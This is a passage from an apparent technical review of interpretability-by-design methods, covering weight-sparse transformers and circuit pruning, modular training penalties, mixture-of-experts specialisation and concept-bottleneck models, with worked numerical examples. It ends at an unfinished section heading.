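The circuit that decides between "]" and "]]" is more revealing, because it has a flaw. It contains 7 nodes and 4 edges and works in three steps:

- The token for an opening bracket activates a detector.
- An attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one channel of the residual stream.
- A second head compares this average with a threshold, and makes the model predict "]]" if the average is high enough.

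The average depends on both the length of the text and the number of brackets. The next table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15 to show how the circuit can go wrong.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | "]", wrong |
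| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | "]]", wrong |

The researchers predicted from the circuit that the complete model would make two mistakes, and it made both. It failed to close long nested lists properly, and these failures varied with the strength of the averaged signal. It also closed a flat list twice when a comment contained unmatched brackets. These results are much better evidence for the circuit than a low loss on the original task, because they come from new inputs and the unpruned model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may average brackets in the same way, but they could also fail for a different reason.

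The full circuit is more complicated than the 4 edges described. A later attention layer repeats almost the same count, which the researchers removed by hand, strengthening the first count to compensate. They also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with 1,217 edges between them, compared with 283 for the channels they described. Sparse training did not prevent duplication in this model, so it reduces entanglement more reliably than duplication, which Kumar and colleagues call fracture.

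The researchers could only partly explain how the network does the task about variables. When the code sets the variable "current" to an empty set, one attention head copies the name "current" onto the token for the set. When the name appears later, a second head uses it to find that token and retrieve the variable's type. This is another case of composition, and the researchers again doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

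### What sparsity costs

For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and improves predictions. Longer training also improves predictions but usually makes the circuits larger.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Modern AI chips get most of their speed from special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form solid blocks, so a sparse model either runs on the slower part of the chip or uses most of its operations to multiply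 by zero. The training method also computes gradients for all the weights that are currently zero.

Better software could recover some of the lost efficiency, but Gao and colleagues conclude that these networks will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to match the abilities of the best models. They also could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, while Qwen3-8B has at least a hundred times as many weights. A review by Barez and colleagues a year later still lists both problems.

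Training a dense network and then deleting its smallest weights does not seem to have the same effect, though it would take far less compute. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that deleting weights from two trained image models made the remaining connections more modular but did not simplify the circuits for recognising particular classes. Its explanation is that a network can organise its computation around sparsity only while it is learning. That fits the OpenAI results, but nobody has yet tested it by training the same image models sparsely from the start.

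Other work starts from a dense network and rewrites it. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits each weight matrix of a trained model into the product of two sparse matrices, which creates new units between them and leads to smaller circuits. Dense models may also need less modification than the OpenAI team assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feedforward neurons give as sparse a description of an ordinary model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders do.

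### Bridges to dense models

OpenAI connects its method to existing models by training a sparse counterpart to a dense model. Before every attention and feedforward layer, a "bridge" converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a second map converts them back.

Training rewards accurate conversion of activations between the two models, but that alone would not make them compute in the same way. The researchers therefore also build hybrids that run the dense model up to some layer, convert its activations, and run the sparse model from there, or that start with the sparse model and finish with the dense one. The hybrid's predictions have to match those of the original dense model wherever the switch occurs. Each hybrid switches only once because training on every possible mixture of layers would take too long.

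A researcher can then change a readable channel in the sparse model and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In one test, the team set the channel that records the type of quotation mark to "single" for a string that had opened with a double mark. The converted change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the other test, they changed a channel that shows whether a line of code should end in a colon, which affected the dense model in the expected direction but more weakly.

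These preliminary results from a four-layer dense model show that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that matters in the dense one. Someone using the sparse model as an explanation would also need to know whether the dense model computes its answer through the same steps, which these results do not show.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

In early 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments with models trained on short, simple stories. The main result was mostly the same. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, although on a task about question marks the difference was small and some sparse models' circuits were no smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but the researcher found several signs that they did not describe what the complete models were doing.

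Pruning can find a small circuit even for a task the model never learned. In one test, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home" and predicts "she", or "he" if the name is male. A circuit of about 10 nodes was enough for this. The researcher then changed the right answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet the pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes, out of thousands, that followed it more than 95% of the time. The method had assembled a new mechanism from parts that happened to be available. The nonsense rule took three times as many nodes as the ordinary one, so circuit size does give some information about whether the model learned a task.

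The same problem appeared in real tasks. One node was active for male names in the complete model but for female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In the pronoun task, an attention head attended back to the name in the complete model but equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only channels that respond to names, so everything else the head copied was close to zero.

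The clearest test used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the correct pronoun refers to the first person. All the examples used for pruning had one male and one female name, so matching the gender of the first name and choosing the opposite gender to the second both gave the right answer. These rules disagree only when both people have the same gender. The complete model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must mostly have been matching the first name. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got almost every same-gender sentence wrong because they used the other rule.

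Pruning can also exploit layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. Removing most of the nodes makes the activations smaller, and the final rescaling then amplifies whatever is left. As a result, a few nodes that contribute only slightly to the right answer in the full model can determine it in the pruned one. Fixing the scaling at its original values made the circuits much larger. It also improved their answers on same-gender sentences in a larger model but made them worse in a smaller one, so it is not a complete solution.

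The replication mostly switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, while OpenAI set them to their averages. This difference somewhat weakens the criticism. The researcher suspects that averages would give more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The OpenAI team had already acknowledged that good circuits were much harder to find under a stricter test, in which they replaced unused nodes with values drawn at random from ordinary text.

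The replication refutes the pruning method, or at least the assumption that a small circuit with a low loss is the one the model uses. The six-piece pronoun circuit that Bushnaq and colleagues found in their own model had the same problem, and testing adversarially chosen removals would be a natural remedy here too. The replication does not refute sparse training, but the 16-fold difference in circuit size depends on the pruning method, and nobody has yet shown that a better method would produce the same difference. The evidence from the bracket counter is more reliable, since the circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the complete model.

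Even with better pruning, researchers would still have to choose which parts of the networks to compare and how to compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. The circuits of a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero seemed to share most of their important attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule had broken the ties the same way for both models. Breaking the ties at random made the overlap fall sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low from the start, and sometimes little better than chance.

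The same study contains more encouraging evidence about composition. Some of its proofs used one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and from q, and others combined two. The circuits for the combined proofs included parts that the single-rule circuits lacked. Switching those parts off in a sparse model made it worse at the combined proofs but hardly affected its performance on the single-rule proofs.

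### Describing single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a single weight has a describable role across all the text a model might see, instead of starting from a chosen task as pruning does. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model, which wrote about 100 candidate descriptions as short computer programs, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

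To score a description of a weight, the researchers removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the description applied. If removing the weight raises the model's loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the description accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. The researchers also restored the weight only where the description did not apply, which should barely lower the loss. If the loss falls only to 2.009, 10% of the effect lies outside the description. A description passed if it covered at least 75% of the effect and left at most 25% outside. It also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, a limit that rules out descriptions such as "any word".

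They then tested each winning description on new text. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose description passed on one new sample, and the share whose description passed reliably across ten.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of stories, from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of stories, same architecture | 9.0% | 1.5% |
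| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models do much better, and the gap widens as the test becomes stricter. The ranking is the same with each of four language models writing the descriptions, although the percentages vary by up to 30 points. The method never prunes a model down to a circuit, so the faithfulness criticism does not apply to this evidence for sparse training.

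At most 15% of the nonzero weights in the better sparse model had a reliable description. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 12 to 31%, and the title of the ICML conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, goes well beyond either figure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that most parameters of a sparse model are easy to explain because they are zero. That is true, but a zero shows only that a connection is missing.

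The percentages also need care because the dense model of stories has about fifty times as many nonzero weights as its sparse counterpart, so 1.5% of its weights is a larger number than 9.6% of the sparse model's. Sparse training may therefore raise the percentage of readable weights more by removing unreadable ones than by creating readable ones. This still helps an inspector, because the readable weights make up more of what the model does.

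One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and an inspector looking only at its activations would call it a digit detector. Such descriptions add detail by dividing most of its nine nonzero input weights according to whether they are for one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers. In a dense network, the inspector would have to sort through thousands of inputs to the same neuron.

The descriptions specify when a weight matters, but not what it computes. They are also limited to programs that use a few neighbouring tokens. A weight that responds to any mention of a person, or to everything inside an open bracket, would count as uninterpretable even if its role were simple, so the true share of describable weights could be higher.

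### Penalising long connections

Unlike limiting the number of connections, an older approach directly encourages them to form clusters. It gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections. The approach is inspired by the brain, where a long nerve fibre takes up room and uses energy.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, called the method brain-inspired modular training. They arranged each layer's neurons in a row and added a cost to the ordinary loss:

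cost = λ · Σ (length of connection × |weight|)

A weight of 0.5 between neurons that are 0.1 apart adds 0.05 to the sum, and the same weight between neurons that are 2 apart adds 1. Gradient descent therefore shrinks long connections unless the network needs them. It can still get stuck when two neurons that work together start far apart, so every few hundred steps the method also tries swapping neurons within a layer. Swapped neurons keep their connections, so a swap changes the connections' lengths but not the network's output.

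On simple formulas, the trained network's connections often matched the structure of the problem. A network trained to compute two formulas with no inputs in common split into two separate halves. Another was trained to compute the distance between two points, which is the square root of a sum of two squares. Only one neuron was active in its third hidden layer, and that neuron's activation closely followed the sum. The penalty can therefore produce networks that reflect a problem's intermediate steps as well as its independent parts, if the problem has them.

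Performance fell only slightly where the task was easy. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. On formulas, the error rose by a quarter in the best case and by a factor of about eleven in the worst, but it stayed small in absolute terms.

Clusters that look separate in a diagram of a network do not always work independently. A network trained on modular addition formed three branches, which Liu and colleagues compare to voters. Two voters who agree can decide an ordinary majority vote without the third, but cutting any one branch reduced the network's accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

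In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and steered a character around a small grid. They replaced the penalty on a weight w with log(1 + c·|w|), where c grows with the connection's length. The original penalty is the same for one weight of 2 as for two weights of 1. With the logarithm and c = 1, the penalty is 1.10 for one weight of 2 and 1.39 for two weights of 1, which favours reducing one of the two weights to zero.

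The networks developed a separate module for each direction of movement, and an automatic procedure could find the modules from the weights and activations. Disabling the module for forward and backward movement in one network reduced those movements by 83%, and disabling the up-and-down module in another reduced them by 95%. In the games with obstacles, the character reached its goal less often with a module disabled, but the share of its moves that ended in failure did not rise. The remaining parts continued to work, which is close to the separation that the earlier definition of a module requires. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less distinct, and disabling one reduced its movements by only 42%.

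When modules first appeared, the networks' success rate was 0.8% lower in one game and about 12% lower in the other two. Training took 17% longer, but the finished networks had about a tenth of the usual number of weights or fewer. In a separate experiment, the sparse wiring helped the researchers find a fault in a network that had learned to play Pong. The network relied heavily on the position of its opponent's paddle, because that opponent always followed the ball, and this strategy would have failed against anyone who played differently. The researchers removed that input and retrained the network, with little loss of performance.

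All these networks are tiny, and no one has used the penalty to train a capable language model. The penalty also builds in the assumption that related jobs should sit close together. That makes a network easier to draw, but it may not suit a problem in which all the jobs need to share a few common parts.

### Modular wiring without a penalty

A few researchers hope that the right architecture will become modular without special pressure. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues at the company Pathway, 2025) makes this claim for a language model inspired by the brain. The paper reports that, given the same data, the model predicts text about as well as GPT-2-style transformers at sizes between 10 million and 1 billion parameters.

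The model has 32,768 neurons, whose activations are never negative and are mostly zero. It uses one matrix to compress their activity into 256 numbers and another to expand these into new activity, so it does not store a weight for each pair of neurons. Multiplying the two matrices gives the strength of each neuron's effect on every other, and these strengths form a graph that researchers can examine for clusters.

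Most of the entries in this graph are noise, because 256 numbers cannot specify a billion independent connections, so Kosowski and colleagues kept only the strongest positive entries. In a section of the graph with 8,192 neurons, one cutoff left 46,820 of 67 million connections. These had high modularity by Newman's measure, and it stayed high when they lowered the cutoff to include many more connections. In random graphs and random matrices of the same form, modularity fell quickly as the cutoff was lowered. Most neurons had few connections while a few had very many, and the graph had a dense core surrounded by a sparser edge.

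The detailed analysis covers one section of one model with 24 million parameters, which the researchers chose as representative after training five. They compared it only with random graphs. An ordinary transformer might look just as modular after the same treatment, so the result is only weak evidence that the architecture is responsible. They also did not disable a cluster to see which abilities it affected. An inspector would learn more from that experiment than from the graph, because Béna and Goodman found that clusters in the wiring can be almost as clear as possible before the parts do different jobs.

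## Dividing a network into experts

A mixture-of-experts model is designed with separate parts from the start. It replaces large dense layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Most of the largest language models now use this design, mainly because it saves computation. A chip can run an expert at full speed or skip it, because each expert is a dense block of weights, while the weights of a sparse model are scattered. This efficiency doesn't mean that each expert does a single job.

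### How the layer works

In a transformer, the experts take the place of a feedforward layer. A matrix W, the router, gives every expert a score for the current token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

p = softmax(Wx)

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts

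Here x is the token's list of activations and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. If k is 2 and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. The other two experts don't run. Many models also have shared experts, which run on every token.

Left to itself, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then get most of the training while the rest stay useless. Designers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss:

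L = n Σ fᵢPᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and k = 1, perfectly even use gives 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. Sending every token to the same expert with full confidence gives 4. The penalty keeps all the experts busy but doesn't affect what any of them is for.

Gao and colleagues classify this design as "explicit modularization" in their survey of intrinsic interpretability, because the router's choices leave a traceable path through separate modules. Each expert has its own weights, but all the selected experts take the same activations as input and add their outputs to the same residual stream, so the interface between them is not narrow. Nothing described so far ensures that an expert has a coherent function, either.

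### What ordinary experts specialise in

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by which experts the router favoured for them. In a standard model, the groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions, proper names, definite articles and forms of "to be". Medical and legal articles both contain all of these, so each article's tokens spread over many groups, and a single task ends up using most of the experts.

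Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) report more favourable results in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They compared 12 models, some mixture-of-experts and some dense, by training small classifiers to detect 58 concepts from as few as one neuron. The best neurons inside experts were much better detectors than the best neurons in dense models, and the gap was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts. The classifiers for each expert received only tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted them.

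Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe whole experts. One expert in the last layer of the open model OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. To test such descriptions, they wrote sentences that should activate each of 30 experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. But OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per layer on each token, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert.

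In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that experts are much more mixed than such descriptions imply. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with about 17 for features picked at random and one for an expert with a single narrow subject. One expert handled herbs and spices as well as C and C++ preprocessor commands, and another handled medical conditions and electronic components.

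Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation, by analogy with superposition in neurons. They suggest two causes:

- Two subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference.
- Load balancing may split subjects up. If a training batch contains only a few documents, the penalty pushes the router to spread even a single subject over all the experts.

Expecting an expert to fit within one cluster is a harsh standard for coherence, since a broad field such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. The average of 11 is well below the random figure, so experts have some thematic unity. Still, a label such as "the medical expert" would leave out most of what a typical expert does.

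The RouterInterp method produces longer descriptions that allow for this. For each of an expert's 45 most predictive features, it collects passages where the feature is active, including some where the router chose the expert and some where it did not. A language model turns these contrasts into one description, and a second model uses it to predict the router's choices on new passages. The predictions' average F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.49 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Predictions based on descriptions from Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 and 0.31.

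Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but on an easier test. Half of their examples were positive, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.67. In the RouterInterp test, only 15% were positive, and the same strategy would score 0.26. Unlike RouterInterp, Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the passages where its output was largest, which may reveal its most prominent function and miss the others. Even the better descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained.

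Some experts are active whatever the subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined three models on exam questions from nine fields. In each layer examined, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received 30% to 70% of the routing weight. In one model, suppressing the committee in a single layer cut correct answers from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer. The researchers did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts. They also measured routing mainly at the last token of each question, and that token may be much the same in every field, so the overlap in experts between fields could be smaller than it looks.

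Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace these patterns to the router. Because a router only multiplies activations by a matrix, it must send tokens with similar activations to similar experts. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activates much the same experts in everyday text as in text about coding. In later layers, where its activations depend more on context, the experts differ. If specialisation only reflects how a model arranges its activations, working out what the experts mean is at least as hard as understanding those activations.

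Reading several layers together may get round this. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports that single experts respond to a mix of concepts, but that the path a token takes through them is much easier to interpret. A colon, for instance, takes different paths when it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes or marks a type in a program. Paths help explain a single token but are less useful for an overview of the model, because a layer that picks 8 of 128 experts can do so in about 1.4 trillion ways.

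Experts sometimes specialise in something other than grammar. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, studied models that process both images and text. Many experts were used much more for one than the other. Image activations grouped by subject, such as medicine, mathematics or satellite photography, while text activations still grouped better by part of speech. Retraining only the experts relevant to a subject matched or beat full retraining in about a quarter of the time. Useful groups of experts can therefore form without special training, but text experts need some added pressure to specialise by subject.

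### One pool of experts for each document

EMO provides that push with one extra rule. During training, the experts for all tokens in a document must come from the same pool, because those tokens usually concern the same subject. Earlier methods sorted the training data into fields such as mathematics and biology and trained experts on each, so people had to choose the fields. EMO needs only the document boundaries.

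In every mixture-of-experts layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. The router computes its usual probabilities for each token.
2. The layer averages these over the document and puts the d experts with the highest averages in the pool.
3. For each token, it sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
4. Each token uses its top k experts from the pool.

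Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 1, d is 2, and the document is cut to three tokens, "tumour the scan".

| Token | A | B | C | D | Ordinary choice | Choice from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tumour | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A | A |
| the | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | C | B |
| scan | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | B | B |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.10 | | |

A and B have the highest averages, so they form the pool. An ordinary router would send "the" to C, which seems to handle articles. EMO can only send it to A or B, whose probabilities for "the" become 0.33 and 0.67 after rescaling, so the token goes to B. If this happens in many medical documents, A and B learn to process whole medical sentences, including the small words. A legal document can use a different pool.

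The rule conflicts with the usual form of load balancing. If the penalty covers only a few documents, it spreads each document's tokens across different experts while the pool restricts them to a shared set, and training becomes unstable. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore measured how often the router used each expert across a much larger batch. The router can then balance expert use across documents without balancing it within each one.

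The size of the pool, d, also has to vary during training. In a trial with d fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, when it used 32 experts, but 33.6% when it used all of them. When d was chosen at random for each training document, the model scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

### How well small groups of experts work

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them on each token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of them shared, and eight are active at a time. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained the model on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion. For comparison, they also trained a standard model with the same architecture and data. The table shows both models' scores with all experts available.

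| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tasks with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO roughly matches the standard model, as the paper says, but it scores lower on four of the five lines, with the largest losses on written answers and arithmetic. Earlier versions trained on 130 billion tokens also scored lower on the same two (49.2 against 51.0, and 4.2 against 5.2), so these losses are probably a small but real effect of the rule and not chance.

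EMO's advantage appears when most of the experts are removed. To build a small model for a field, the researchers ran a few example questions, ranked the experts in each layer by average router probability, and deleted the rest. With 25% of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on questions from that field, while the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5% left, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, a 15-point loss leaves the standard model barely better than chance.

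The written answers show the same contrast. In one problem, Harry slept 9 hours, James slept two thirds as long, and the model had to find the difference. With eight experts per layer, EMO gave the correct answer, 3, while the standard model kept repeating the number 2005.

Small groups of experts from the standard model still performed poorly when chosen by a more sophisticated method, which suggests that the model contains no small groups that would work well. For EMO, a single prompt containing a few worked questions was enough to find a good group. The exception was the miscellaneous category of exam questions, where small groups of experts did worse than small models trained from scratch. The researchers left this category out of their averages, arguing that it isn't a single field. The poor result fits their claim that skills have become localized, but excluding it means the averages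 describe tasks that suit the method.

Existing models may not need retraining from scratch. The researchers took the standard model after its 1 trillion tokens of training and applied the pool rule only during the final 50 billion. The table compares the resulting model's MMLU scores with EMO's.

| Experts kept per layer | Rule applied throughout | Rule applied only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
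| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With 32 experts, the late version lost 3.5 points after about 5% more training, far less than the standard model lost. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make existing large models modular.

### What a pool tells an inspector

When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by EMO's routing, the groups corresponded to subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics, and most of a document's tokens fell into the same group. An inspector could therefore see roughly which part of the model is handling a text. The researchers suggest monitoring for mismatches that deserve a closer look, such as a model answering a maths question mainly with experts for creative writing. They have not yet tested whether such mismatches predict errors.

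They also suggest switching off groups of experts, such as those for gambling in a product for children, or those for biomedical knowledge that someone could misuse. Their main experiment shows that a small group is enough to preserve a skill, but not that the other experts lack it, so it does not show that switching off a group would work. Showing that would require the other half of a double dissociation, in which removing the maths group destroys the model's ability to do maths but not its knowledge of history.

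Different pools probably duplicate some of what they learn. In the example above, expert B had to learn to process "the" because C was outside the pool, and experts in a legal pool would have to learn it too. The shared expert can do some of this common work, but the training objective doesn't penalize two pools for learning the same thing. EMO may therefore separate subjects partly by giving up reuse. If so, it would reduce entanglement between subjects but add to what Kumar and colleagues call fracture.

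One experiment suggests that engineers can update one group of experts separately, though the other experts still affect the result. The researchers took 32 experts per layer out of EMO, trained them further on their own, and put them back. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the 32 experts alone.

The largest limitation for an inspector is that a group of experts can still be large, and each expert is a dense network. A quarter of EMO is about 3.5 billion parameters. Knowing that the model can do arithmetic with only that quarter narrows the search by a factor of four, but it doesn't explain how the model adds, because the pools of experts follow the subjects of documents rather than the steps of a computation.

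### Making the experts readable

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, start from the same limitation. They point out that a mixture of experts is mathematically equivalent to one very wide feedforward layer in which most neurons are off, since the neurons of unselected experts contribute nothing. In their preliminary tests, wide layers with few active neurons were easier to interpret. But nearly all neurons inside the selected experts are still active, and the router selects experts for performance alone.

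Their design, MoE-X, changes both. Each expert uses ReLU, so that many of its neurons are off, and the router prefers the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Counting these would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number as

D · Φ(μ/σ)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the predicted mean and spread of the neurons' inputs, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With 2,048 neurons, an expert with μ/σ = 0 should have about 1,024 active, and one with μ/σ = −1 about 325. The router favours the second.

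Yang and colleagues tested the design on models that learned chess from game records, because a chess position gives an objective list of things a neuron might represent. All the models used the same number of parameters per move. Each model received two scores, one for how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board and one for how well the board can be reconstructed from the neurons together.

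| Model | Detection | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| With the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| With ReLU only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Dividing the network into experts produced almost all of the gain in detection, and ReLU produced most of the further gain in reconstruction. The new router added little. ReLU made a dense model slightly less readable, so it seems to help only when combined with experts. The small version of MoE-X predicted ordinary text better than a dense GPT-2 model, though it used more parameters per token. On most of the tests, it was slightly worse than a standard mixture of experts.

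These scores describe neurons inside the experts. They don't cover the experts' outputs, which overlap because several experts add to the same entries of the residual stream at once. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) removes this overlap. Every expert still reads all the activations, but each can write to only one entry of the layer's output, which no other expert in that layer can change. The model has 768 tiny experts per layer, one for each entry, and runs 38 of them per token.

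To measure readability, a language model described each entry from passages where it was strongly active. The score measures how much better this description fitted new passages for that entry than other entries' descriptions did. The new design scored 0.523, a dense model 0.375, and a standard mixture of experts 0.268. The last result is compatible with the findings of Herbst and colleagues, because clean neurons inside experts can still produce a muddled sum. A sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's outputs scored 0.489, so the new design was similarly readable without an extra tool.

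Researchers can also edit the entries directly. Given "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees". Mankash and colleagues copied the values of seven entries from that prompt to "A rectangle has four", and the prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees". In another test, they used 15 entries to detect dangerous requests and then added a stored pattern to seven entries to make the model refuse. The model began to refuse 99 of 100 dangerous requests, but also 9 of 100 harmless ones. The same procedure on the dense model worked for only two of the dangerous requests.

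Making the outputs readable worsened prediction compared with a standard mixture of experts, which reached a loss of 2.22 against the new design's 2.417, though with 3% more computation and a third more parameters. The new design still did slightly better than a dense model with the same computation per token, which had a loss of 2.452. All three are small models trained on 10 billion tokens, a hundredth of what EMO's main training used. The entries are also separate only within one layer's output, since attention and later layers can mix them again. The computation inside each expert is no more transparent than before, although with eight hidden neurons there is much less of it to examine.

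## Layers of named concepts and separate streams

In most of the designs so far, researchers trained the parts first and then tried to work out what each one did. A concept bottleneck reverses this order. People first choose a list of concepts, and training then ties one variable to each. The model computes the concepts from the input and the answer from the concepts alone:

input x → concepts c → output y

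Koh and colleagues formalised the design for classifiers in 2020. It needs training data with labels for the concepts as well as the answers.

### A prediction from three concepts

Suppose a model uses three concepts to choose between "judge" and "referee" as the next word. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1, and its contribution to a word's score is the activation times a fixed weight.

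| Concept | Activation | Contribution to "judge" | Contribution to "referee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Sport | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Formal tone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 |
| Total | | 4.6 | 1.5 |

If these are the only two candidates, softmax gives "judge" a probability of 96%. Switching off "law" lowers its score to 1.0 and its probability to 38%. Readers can calculate this from the table without running the model, because the change can't affect any later layer. Less obviously, switching off "formal tone" raises the score of "referee" to 2.0, because the concept had been lowering it.

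### Lost accuracy, side channels and leakage

If each concept is either on or off, three concepts allow only eight combinations, so the model can make at most eight different predictions. It would make the same prediction for a formal text about a murder trial and one about a will. In their survey of intrinsic interpretability, Gao and colleagues write that the usual reason strict bottlenecks lose accuracy is that they discard useful information the chosen concepts don't cover.

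Graded activations let some of that information back in. The model could set "law" to 0.90 for trials and 0.91 for wills, and training on the final answers rewards it for doing so. This is called concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. The contribution computed for such a variable is still correct, but the variable's label is incomplete. Koh and colleagues avoided the problem by training the second step on the true concept labels instead of the model's own estimates. A model trained only this way never learns to handle errors in its estimates.

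A more common way to recover accuracy is to add a side channel, a set of unnamed variables z that the second step can also use, so that y = f(c, z). But z can also carry the information that the named concepts were supposed to carry. In the example, suppose the side channel adds 3.6 to "judge" in legal texts and the weight on "law" falls to zero. The model's predictions don't change, and "law" still detects legal texts as accurately as before, but switching it off no longer affects the predictions. Neither the model's accuracy nor the accuracy of its concept labels would reveal this.

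Gao and colleagues describe a 2025 language model, CB-LLM, that uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel. Another approach represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. The list captures more nuance, but it can also carry more information beyond the named concept.

### Steerling's two vocabularies

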